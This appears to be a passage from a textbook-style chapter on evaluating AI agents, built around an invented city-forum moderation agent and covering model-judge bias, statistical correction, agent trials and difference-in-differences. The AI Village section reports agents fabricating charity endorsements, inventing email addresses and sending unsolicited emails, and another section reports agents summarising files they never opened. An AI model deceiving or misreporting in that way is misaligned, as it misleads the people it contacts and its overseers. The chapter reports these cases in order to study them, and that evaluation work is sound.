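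Comparison lets people use standards they cannot put into words, but it yields only a ranking, so a condescending message can win if the other is worse. It helps to include a reference of known quality, such as the two human players in BASALT. The city could give a human moderator the same hidden posts, ask for a message to each author, and have judges compare the moderator's messages with the agent's. This would suit the comparison standard, which requires the agent to do at least as well as human moderators.

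### Asking an expert for an overall judgement

An expert can also read the whole record and judge its quality without a list of criteria or another record to compare it with. BASALT used a similar method for its 2022 research prizes. Five advisers each read descriptions of the teams' methods, watched their agents and chose one team. Their votes went to three teams, which had come second, ninth and eleventh in the main ranking. The advisers were judging the research rather than the agents' performance, so their choices need not match the ranking. But the votes show that experts can reward qualities that a score misses, and that they may not agree on a winner.

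An experienced moderator who reads a month of the forum agent's messages might notice that it apologises to residents who write well and lectures those who don't. No single message would reveal this pattern, and nobody would have thought to put it in the rubric. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes expert annotation as the best form of human evaluation but too slow and expensive for continuous use. It notes that in practice expert annotation is mostly used to check cheaper methods. The city could ask a moderator to review a sample each quarter and turn what she finds into new criteria.

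### How well model judges agree with people

The city can also use a model judge for the hostile share. Suppose it sets aside 400 random exchanges from one quarter, and trained readers label them without seeing the model's verdicts. The results in this example are invented.

| | Readers: hostile | Readers: civil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags as hostile | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| Judge does not flag | 3 | 359 | 362 |
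| Total | 22 | 378 | 400 |

The judge agrees with the readers on 378 exchanges, or 94.5 per cent. That sounds good until we notice that a judge that never flagged anything would also agree on 378, the number of civil exchanges. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. The forum's judge has a kappa of 0.61, and a judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

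*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges in about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a common test of paired answers with expert verdicts, the judge with the highest kappa matched the experts' choices 85 per cent of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Part of the gap probably arises because the 85 per cent figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie. The judges' ranking also depended on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can pick the objectively correct answer. The city therefore has to test any judge on the city's own exchanges.

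Human and model judges seem to agree most when the criteria are concrete. In *SecRespond* (2026), a security expert and three model judges used the same rubric to grade agents' responses to cyberattacks. Their agreement reached a weighted kappa of 0.94, though with only one expert. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists and a model judge gave identical scores on 91.8 per cent of the rubric items.

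Broader questions are harder to judge. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked twelve model judges to compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best judge matched the human verdict 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for always giving the most common verdict. The judge would look better by kappa or a similar measure, and newer models may do better still. But the results give the city reason to trust a model more on whether a message suggests another wording than on whether it sounds natural.

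### Biases of model judges

A model judge comparing two answers may systematically favour the one shown first or the one shown second. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The two biased models gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, so they would have looked reliable if tested only for consistency.

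Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed little in that test (0.041). But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs after the order was changed, choosing whichever summary came second in 794 of them. With long texts, GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 55.6 per cent of the pairs in one dataset, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

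The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length for any of their 21 judges. Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of their twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. The comparison with people matters because a longer answer may be better. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the models may have been responding to length while people responded to padding. The city can test its own judge by adding a sentence with no content to some of the agent's messages and seeing whether the scores rise. This test is even more important if a developer plans to train the agent on the judge's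 scores.

Model judges may also favour their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. If $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, and $J$ is the number of judges, then

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \ne j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

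shows how many places higher model $j$ ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. Because every judge ranks the same answer, a model that writes good answers gets no credit for bias. The mean was 1.22 places. All eight models favoured their own answers, with or without a rubric, and telling them who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that a judge model's preference for its own answers always shows favouritism. A model that answered a question wrongly may also be unable to judge answers to it, and may choose its own by guessing. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and tested whether the judge had favoured its own more strongly than the replacement. About half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant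 in this test.

Guessing alone does not easily explain the medical results. Random ranking would pull every answer towards the middle, so the models with the best answers should have ranked themselves too low. A more benign explanation is that a model uses the same standard to write an answer and to judge it. Either way, the score is higher than an outside judge would give.

The city should choose a judge from a different model family than the forum agent's. This only partly solves the problem, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that function similarly to them. The city should also check the judge separately in each language. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found model judges tend to give lower scores to text in languages with little training data. Such a judge could mark the agent down for writing to residents in their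 own language.

An overall agreement figure can hide differences in judges' biases. For example, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that three of four judges had a preference for length and the fourth did not. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help, because they may share the same errors. None of the voting panels that Mikhailov and colleagues tried did better than the best single judge.

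### When people disagree

People disagree with each other, even though we treat their verdicts as correct when we check a model judge against them. After Peng and colleagues removed subjective criteria, their two groups of labellers still agreed on 90.4 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.81. No judge can agree fully with both groups, so a model that agrees with people about 90 per cent of the time may be as good a judge as another person.

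A model judge's ratings can correlate more strongly with the average of two experts' ratings than the experts' ratings do with each other. *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between two experts' ratings of an agent's analyses and treats this as the most that could realistically be expected from a model. But it compares the models with the experts' average, which contains less random error than either expert's ratings. If the experts' errors were independent, a judge that captured exactly what their ratings had in common would correlate with their average at about 0.95.

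Some disagreement is noise, such as when a tired reader skips a line. The city can detect this noise with repeat labelling, which it already uses to check its instruments. If a reader's verdicts on the same item change at random, the city should average more readings or train the readers better. If each reader's verdicts stay the same but the readers still disagree, they are probably applying different standards.

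Suppose the readers split on 40 exchanges, many with remarks like "You should be grateful to have a roof at all." Readers who rent their homes call 30 of the 40 hostile, and homeowners call 10 hostile. Two weeks later, nearly all the readers give the same verdicts. A majority vote would depend on how many renters the city hired. The city should report both rates and ask the council which reading of its definition it intends.

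People can also disagree because they weigh the criteria differently, as the rival supporters do in Gallie's example of a championship. In about 10 per cent of the comparisons in PRIMEAPE, the annotators preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a different criterion, so the overall winner could depend on how much weight each criterion got.

Disagreement can also mean that the rubric is unclear, which suggests rewriting the disputed criteria. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five model judges on three datasets. A model rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human labels. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria. On a dataset of news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised the judges' agreement with each other by 0.069, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, while the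 control had little effect. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the thresholds the study had set in advance.

The judges' disagreement helped identify unclear criteria, but rewording them did not bring them closer to what the experts meant. So if the forum's judges disagree about whether a message "lectures" a resident, the city should ask residents what they would call a lecture rather than have a model decide.

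### Correcting a judge's error rate

Even a biased judge can help the city estimate how many exchanges are hostile, as long as the city knows how often it errs. Suppose the judge labels the quarter's other 12,000 exchanges and flags 9 per cent of them. Its sensitivity, the share of hostile exchanges that it flags, is 0.85. Its specificity, the share of civil exchanges that it leaves alone, is 0.95. If $\theta$ is the true hostile share, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the judge flags a share

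$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

The first term counts hostile exchanges that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.09 - 0.05}{0.80} = 0.05.$$

So about 5 per cent of the exchanges are hostile, not 9. The judge misses some hostile exchanges, but it mislabels a larger number of civil ones as hostile because civil exchanges are far more common.

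The city has to estimate the two error rates from exchanges that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. For independent samples, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) + (1-\theta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat q_0) + \theta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat q_1)}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

If readers had labelled 100 hostile and 500 civil exchanges from earlier quarters to estimate the error rates, the 95 per cent interval would run from 2.6 to 7.4 per cent. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, so labelling more civil exchanges would narrow the interval most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the labelling between hostile and civil exchanges.

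This method assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the new exchanges as for the labelled ones. If the specificity had fallen to 0.93, perhaps because residents had become more sarcastic, the same 9 per cent would imply a hostile share of 2.6 per cent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's distribution assuming that the two samples are independent and that $q_0 + q_1$ is not exactly 1. If the sum is close to 1, the judge does little better than chance and the estimate becomes unstable.

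Too few labels can also produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

The city can also measure how far off the judge's overall rate is, without estimating the two error rates. This method, called prediction-powered inference, uses the 400 exchanges from the audit. The judge flagged 9.5 per cent of them and the readers 5.5 per cent, so the judge's rate was 4 percentage points too high. The judge flagged 9 per cent of the other 12,000 exchanges, and subtracting the 4 points gives 5 per cent, the same estimate as before.

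*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a more general formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{audit}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the share that the readers called hostile, $\hat p_{\text{audit}}$ is the share of the same exchanges that the judge flagged, and $\hat p$ is the share it flagged elsewhere. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the calculation above, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. If the audit has $n$ exchanges, the rest of the quarter has $N$, and $Y$ and $\hat Y$ are the readers' and the judge's verdicts on one exchange, the variance is approximately

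$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - \lambda \hat Y)}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)}{N}.$$

A 95 per cent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The table shows the methods applied to the invented figures.

| Method | Estimate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 12,000 exchanges | 9.0 | 8.5 to 9.5 |
| Readers alone, 400 exchanges | 5.5 | 3.3 to 7.7 |
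| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 5.0 | 2.6 to 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 5.0 | 2.7 to 7.3 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 5.25 | 3.5 to 7.0 |

The judge alone gives the worst estimate but the narrowest interval, because the interval accounts for the number of exchanges and not for the judge's errors. With $\lambda = 1$, the judge's 12,000 verdicts add nothing to the precision of the readers' 400, since the judge's false alarms add as much noise as the extra data removes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, close to the best value here, the interval is as narrow as one from about 650 reader labels alone. The city should choose the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance, not the one that gives the estimate it prefers.

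Prediction-powered inference requires the audited exchanges to be a random sample of the quarter being measured, so the city needs a new audit every quarter. Auditing only the exchanges that residents complained about would give the wrong correction. The method still works if the judge's error rates change from one quarter to the next, whereas the city can reuse known error rates only while they remain stable.

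These variance formulas treat exchanges as independent, but one quarrel can produce thirty hostile exchanges in a single thread. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly resampling whole groups and recalculating the estimate each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole scientific papers, along with the judge's error rates, and uses the middle 95 per cent of 10,000 results as the interval. The city could resample whole threads instead.

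Both methods also assume the readers' labels are correct. If the readers overlook insults in a language they barely know, the corrected rate will be too low by the same amount. The readers also need to label before seeing the judge's verdict, which could sway them.

Correcting the rate also doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. In the invented audit, the judge flagged some exchanges as hostile, and the readers considered half of them civil. The city can use this judge to estimate how hostile the forum is, but a person should read an exchange before anyone accuses a resident of hostility.

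## Testing agents in trials and isolating their effect

Judges need a record to score. The forum agent produces one every day, but a city choosing an agent or deciding whether to keep one can also run a trial. The city gives the agent the goal under known conditions and records what the agent does and what changes. The trial can show how the agent behaves when it has to work out for itself what the goal requires.

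### Two weeks of reducing global poverty

In the AI Village, a public experiment, each agent has its own computer, full internet access and a group chat with the others. On 20 October 2025 the organisers gave about ten agents the goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". They asked the agents to work on nothing else until the next goal began, "unless you manage to eradicate global poverty!", a joke that was the only satisfaction condition they gave.

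According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a summary on the project's website, the agents decided to build a benefits screener, a site that tells people which public programmes they may qualify for. They spent most of the first week listing programmes from several countries in a spreadsheet, sharing files that the others could not open, and repairing a page about Brazil. When an organiser pointed out that the Brazil page was still broken, they divided the work, and Claude Opus 4.1 put a separate screener online that covered more than 15 programmes in six countries. The agents then tried to advertise on Reddit, which blocked them, so they emailed charities instead. They spent the final day trying to add two spaces to a configuration file but did not succeed, and the summary records no users.

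Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, wrote this summary, which contains mistakes, as a note on the page warns it may. The headline lists zero replies, while the text mentions one refusal, from the charity Heifer International. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the organisers' own account of the emails, Tekofsky reports two refusals, which different people at Heifer sent to different agents. The summary also wrongly states that Heifer had reviewed the screener. Heifer had written only that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. An agent that also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made the same mistake during the run, when it took the polite refusal as proof that Heifer had reviewed the tool.

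The summary also overstates the success of the emails. It reports that the agents contacted more than 50 organisations, with three messages bouncing in the first wave, and describes their work as "professional execution". Tekofsky counted about 300 emails that the Claude agents tried to send while working on this goal and another, which was to create a popular puzzle game. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. The charities' silence is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of the screener.

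Most of the emails also contained false claims, which grew as the agents copied them from one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had "validated" the screener, and called this "social proof". It later told another charity that Heifer had tested how fast the screener loaded, when one of the agents had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the screener. Claude Opus 4.1 had correctly interpreted the refusal it received, but after dozens of emails it described the screener as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Its memory file contained both the refusal and the claim of social proof.

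Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in these agents' reasoning, though agents do sometimes state one. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky reports that the organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to fabricate something and then did so. An evaluator who searched only for stated intentions would have missed the emails to charities. To catch those, someone had to compare them with what Heifer actually wrote.

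The agents built a working screener, but they misled the people they asked for help, and there is no sign that they made anyone less poor. The global poverty rate could not have shown whether they did, because other causes change it far more over two weeks than ten agents could. An evaluator would have to look for much more direct effects of the agents' work, such as whether anyone claimed a benefit after using the screener.

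### What one run can show

Tekofsky calls the Village an "existence proof, not a controlled experiment". The poverty run proves that agents can invent endorsements while pursuing a benevolent goal, which is reason enough to check outgoing messages. But one run can't show how often this happens or what causes it. The Village has a single copy of each model, and that copy's memory shapes what it does next. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded errors in its memory during a competition to sell merchandise, then mistook its next misclick for another fault in the system. A fresh copy might have behaved differently. The agents also influence each other, so four agents repeating the same claim about Heifer are not four independent observations.

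The agents behaved similarly in another run, which makes it less likely that the behaviour was an accident. In December 2025 the organisers asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators, several of whom complained. Willison, a software developer who looked into the incident, describes one recipient's anger. The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. A trial with real email accounts can harm people who never agreed to take part, so a city should restrict what an agent can send before testing how it behaves.

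In April 2026 the organisers repeated one of the first goals from 2025, which was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. Unlike kindness, money is easy to count. The agents raised $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), another machine-written summary. An earlier group had raised about $2,000 in 2025, but in *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) AI Digest judges the newer agents' work more impressive, which included several websites and a promotional video.

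The 2026 agents used newer models than the 2025 agents, but they also worked alone, whereas people could talk to the 2025 agents and help them. The organisers suspect that an AI fundraiser had also lost some of its novelty by 2026. Because these changes happened together, the totals cannot show whether newer models are worse at raising money, or how much any one change contributed.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days with the same roles and rules, changing only the language models that controlled the inhabitants. One town governed itself stably, while the population of another died out. But each set of models was tested in only one town, so chance may explain part of the difference. Isolating the models' effect would require several towns for each set.

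### Values that agents express

Small simulated tasks are much easier to repeat. *Agent-ValueBench* contains 4,335 tasks in 394 software environments. Each task requires the agent to act in a situation where two values conflict, without mentioning either value. For example, the forum agent might have to settle a quarrel between neighbours when its files contain one neighbour's old complaints. It would have to choose between quoting the complaints, which favours openness, and leaving them out, which favours privacy.

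For each of the two values, a judge scores several kinds of behaviour as 0, 1 or 2. If behaviour $k$ has weight $w_k$ and score $y_k$, the agent's adherence to the value in that task is

$$A = R\,\frac{\sum_k w_k y_k}{2\sum_k w_k},$$

where $R$ sets the scale. The highest possible score is $R$, because the denominator is what the agent would get by scoring 2 on everything. Averaging over tasks gives the agent's adherence to the value. To find its priorities, the benchmark counts which value scored higher in each task and fits a Bradley–Terry model, a method for turning paired contests into a ranking. The model gives each value a strength $\theta$, so that value $v$ beats value $u$ with probability

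$$\frac{\theta_v}{\theta_v+\theta_u}.$$

The 14 models had fairly similar priorities. Privacy ranked last among 14 everyday values for ten models and no higher than twelfth for the other four. This would matter to a city that expects its agent to protect residents' details.

The results also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. *Agent-ValueBench* tested three models in four harnesses. GPT-5.4's score for discomfort with ambiguity rose from 4.08 in a simple harness to 8.48 in Codex. In 74 per cent of the 93 comparisons, a model's adherence to a value varied by more than one point between harnesses. The study compares this with gaps of 0.33 to 1.25 points between model families, but those gaps are between averages over many values, which hide large differences on single values. On purity, Grok 4.20 scored 3.27 and Gemini 3 Flash 8.40. There is therefore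 little reason to think that the harness matters more than the model. The city should test the whole system it plans to use, including its instructions. When the researchers gave three models a target order for five values, an ordinary prompt put an average of 1.3 values in the right place. The average was 3.7 when they used a skill, a set of instructions embedded in the harness, with the best harness for each model.

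All these scores measure which values an agent's choices express. The benchmark deliberately treats the two values in a task as equally good, so a high score for loyalty is not better than a low one. It also does not record the effects of the choices. An agent could put newcomers first in every conflict and still drive them away with clumsy messages.

### Values served, according to a model

In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to score how much an agent's actions advance a set of values. Their agent, ValuePlanner, operates in a simulated home and has to decide what to do without being given a task. Its persona is a set of weights for seven values, such as achievement, pleasure and stewardship. A language model proposes goals, such as a tidy room, and criticises its own proposals, and a conventional planning program works out the steps.

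If $g_{t,i}$ is the gain in value $i$ from action $t$, and $w_i$ is the persona's weight for that value, the total gain is

$$G = \sum_t \sum_i w_i\, g_{t,i}.$$

A language model estimates the gains, with instructions to give less credit for repeating similar actions. The second measure, preference alignment, tests whether the agent acted consistently with its persona. The evaluator infers the persona from the actions alone and compares the inferred ranking of the values with the true one, where a score of 1 means the rankings match. The third measure is the number of different action types. Zhang and colleagues compared ValuePlanner with four existing designs in ten scenarios. The last column of the table is the value gain divided by the number of action types, a ratio they do not report.

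| Agent | Value gain | Preference alignment | Action types | Gain per action type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.27 | 1.05 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 | 1.09 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 | 1.11 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.10 | 1.18 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.07 | 1.06 |

ValuePlanner has by far the highest gain. Zhang and colleagues argue that it did not achieve this by repeating one high-gain action, and the variety of its actions supports that claim. But the gain per action type is almost the same for all five agents, so ValuePlanner may have scored higher mainly because it used more types of action. It was no more in character than ReAct, which had the lowest gain. ValuePlanner also had an advantage because its designers built it to maximise the formula that the evaluator used.

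Zhang and colleagues checked the evaluator against people's judgments. Thirteen participants compared pairs of runs, and their preferences correlated strongly with the model's scores. In a second study, people who watched 16 runs guessed the agent's priorities better than chance. Both studies are small, but they make it plausible that the scores track something people recognise. Applying the method to a forum is a harder problem, because ValuePlanner's agent is alone in its home and the values are its own. The evaluator can credit it with stewardship for tidying a room, regardless of whether anyone wanted the room tidied. On a forum, the residents determine whether an agent has served their values.

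### Reading without acting

An agent with an open goal may also do hardly anything. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four workplaces out of files: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. Each contained problems the agent could have worked on, such as overdue reviews or an unfair distribution visible only by comparing several files, and the right solution could be checked against the records. Only the agent changed the files, so it could not be reacting to outside events.

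Ten models worked in these files under three open instructions, such as "Do what you want.", and one explicit task, to write a short summary. They completed 2,400 runs of up to 50 steps. With the open instructions, the agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. With the explicit task, they produced something in 86 per cent of runs but read the records in only half, so they often summarised files they had not opened. In a further 600 runs, Kozachek and Srivastava asked the agents to have a look at the files and see what needed doing, as a busy manager might. Models from the earlier runs behaved almost as they had under the open instructions, and worked on one of the planted problems in 3.1 per cent of runs.

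Counting output would reward the wrong agents. Apertus-8B was the most productive model, with output in 90 per cent of open-ended runs, but in 52 per cent of its runs it wrote only boilerplate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took part only in the additional runs, worked on a planted problem in 87 per cent of them, but in 35 per cent it left a file that contradicted the records. Kozachek and Srivastava therefore sort the runs by outcome. Of the open-ended runs, 80.3 per cent reached the time or step limit with nothing written, 2.7 per cent stopped after reading, 6.3 per cent produced only boilerplate, 9.3 per cent produced a file that agreed with the records, and 1.4 per cent produced one that contradicted them.

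A European university used the test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. It picked Mistral-Small-2603, one of the least productive models, because none of its files was boilerplate or contradicted the records. The choice makes sense if wrong advice is the main danger. But a model that rarely writes has few chances to be wrong, and a forum agent that acted as rarely would leave newcomers without an answer.

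The test may also make agents look more passive than they would be at work. They could not ask a person a question, although in 32.4 per cent of the open-ended runs they wrote that they needed an instruction. Most of the models were also small or at least a year old, so newer ones may well do more. The checks against the records are the most useful part for an evaluator because they show whether the work was correct, not just whether the agent was active. However, a correct report on an unfair budget helps people only if someone acts on it.

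### What would have happened without the agent

None of these trials can show that an agent improved anyone's life, because that requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent (the counterfactual).

Take the forum's return rate. For each newcomer, let $Y(1)$ be 1 if she would post again within a month with the agent moderating and 0 if she would not, and let $Y(0)$ be the same with human moderators. The agent's average effect is

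$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)].$$

Each newcomer experiences only one kind of moderation, so the city can't see whether that person would have returned under the other. It has to compare different people, who may differ in other ways. If the agent welcomes newcomers who write confidently and human moderators handle the rest, the agent's newcomers will return more often even if its welcome makes no difference.

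Random assignment deals with this. If a coin toss decides who gets the agent ($T=1$) and who gets human moderators ($T=0$), the two groups will be alike on average, including in ways nobody has thought to measure. The difference between the groups then estimates the effect without bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=0] = \tau.$$

Chance can still make the groups differ in any one trial, but we can use the standard error to estimate how much. People can also drop out after the coin toss. If the agent's unhappiest newcomers leave before they answer a survey, the survey will make the agent look better than it is.

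### An experiment on political hostility

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports an experiment on whether hostile political posts make people feel colder towards the other party. That feeling is about as hard to define as inclusiveness. The experiment changed the order of posts on the platform X rather than testing an agent, but the same design would work for one. The figures below come from the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

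The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in the summer before the 2024 US presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that could intercept their feed and reorder it within about three seconds. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for undemocratic practices, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group, and a parallel experiment added more hostile posts to the feeds of another. Each experiment also had a control group whose feeds were left unchanged.

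In total, 1,256 people finished, 727 of them in the experiment that reduced hostile posts. They rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts, compared with control | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Effect on warmth in the final survey (95% interval) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
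| Effect on warmth in surveys within the feed (95% interval) | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that the two-degree effects are equivalent to three years or a little more of the long-term decline in warmth between the parties in the United States. The intervals from the final survey only just exclude zero, so the true effect could be much smaller. But the two experiments changed exposure to hostile posts in opposite directions and produced opposite effects, which would be a surprising coincidence if the posts made no difference.

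The findings also depended on which outcome was measured. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger (by 5.05 points out of 100) and less sadness (by 3.68 points) while using the feed, but the final survey found no significant effect on emotions. The treatments also had no significant effect on how often people reposted or liked posts or how much time they spent on the platform, so an evaluator who relied on these engagement figures would have missed the effects that the trial did find.

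About 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. However, the final survey took place the day after the treatment ended, so it cannot show whether the warmth lasted. The results may also not apply to other people, because the participants were party supporters who already saw political posts and agreed to use X in a web browser. Warmth towards the other party is also only a proxy for a healthier democracy.

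### When the agent's effect spreads

Assigning people by coin toss isolates the effect only if one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome. This was probably nearly true on X, where the participants were a tiny share of the users. But because they were so few, the experiment cannot show what would happen if X reordered everybody's feed. People might then stop writing hostile posts because hardly anyone would see them.

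The assumption fails on a city forum. Suppose the city randomly assigns each newcomer to a treatment or control group, and the agent answers only those in the treatment group. A newcomer who gets a good answer may stay and start answering others, including people in the control group. Both groups then return more often, and the difference between them understates the agent's effect. Spillover can also exaggerate the effect. If the agent moderates half the threads strictly and quarrelsome residents move to the other half, the agent's threads will look better partly because the others have become worse.

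The city can reduce spillover by assigning whole sections of the forum, rather than individual residents, to the agent or to human moderators. If each district has its own section and residents mostly stay in theirs, few people will experience both kinds of moderation. The city could also switch the whole forum between the agent and human moderators every few weeks, in random order. It would need to ignore the first days after each switch, because effects of the previous period can carry over, but this would not correct for residents who left in an earlier period and have not returned.

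### An invented trial of the forum agent

In practice the council may refuse to draw lots. Suppose the forum has 20 district sections and the council had first tried the agent for a year in ten of them, starting with the districts that asked for it. Human moderators kept the other ten. Since the two sets of districts may have differed from the beginning, the city compares how much each changed. This method is known as difference-in-differences:

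$$\hat\tau = (\bar Y_{\text{agent, after}} - \bar Y_{\text{agent, before}}) - (\bar Y_{\text{human, after}} - \bar Y_{\text{human, before}}).$$

All the figures in this example are invented. Each of the four rates is based on 1,000 first-time posters.

| | Year before the trial | Year of the trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections with the agent | 30% | 38% | +8 points |
| Sections with human moderators | 31% | 37% | +6 points |
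| Difference | −1 point | +1 point | +2 points |

The return rate rose by 8 points in the agent's sections, but it also rose by 6 points where there was no agent, perhaps because the council had begun to reply to suggestions. Only the remaining 2 points could be due to the agent. If the city looked only at the agent's sections, it might credit the agent with the whole rise, since 8 points with a standard error of about 2.1 is far too large to put down to chance.

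Even those 2 points may be chance. The standard error of a difference-in-differences combines the uncertainty of all four rates:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.38 \times 0.62 + 0.31 \times 0.69 + 0.37 \times 0.63}{1000}} \approx 0.030.$$

This is 3 points, more than the estimated effect. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −4 to +8 points, so the trial does not show whether the agent had an effect. The agent may have driven some newcomers away or brought back several more out of every hundred.

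The estimate also assumes that the return rate would have changed equally in both sets of districts without the agent. The city cannot test this directly. If a tenants' association held its evening classes only in districts that had asked for the agent, the classes could account for the 2 points. The city can check whether the rates in the two sets of districts moved together in earlier years, which would make the assumption more believable but wouldn't prove it. If the city had chosen the districts by lot, it could have compared the rates in the year of the trial without needing the assumption. That comparison gives 1 point, with a standard error of 2.2.

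The true uncertainty is probably larger, because newcomers in the same section read the same threads and meet the same neighbours. With 100 newcomers per section each year, even a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, after allowing for lasting differences between sections, would nearly double the variance and raise the standard error from 3.0 to 4.2 points. To calculate the standard error properly, the city has to treat the section as the unit of analysis, and it has only 20 sections.

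The forum is too small to provide enough data. Even if newcomers' outcomes were independent, a trial would need about 17,500 newcomers in each of the four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 2 points, and the forum has only 8,000 registered residents. With 1,000 in each group, the city could expect to detect only effects of about 8 points or more.

The council should therefore decide before the trial how large an effect would matter. If it would keep the agent only for an improvement of at least 10 points, the invented result counts against the agent, although a standard error of 4.2 would make even that uncertain. If 2 points would be enough, the city could run the trial jointly with other cities or choose an outcome that varies less from person to person, such as a rating that each newcomer gives several times. If it does neither, it will have to decide without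 knowing the agent's effect on the return rate.

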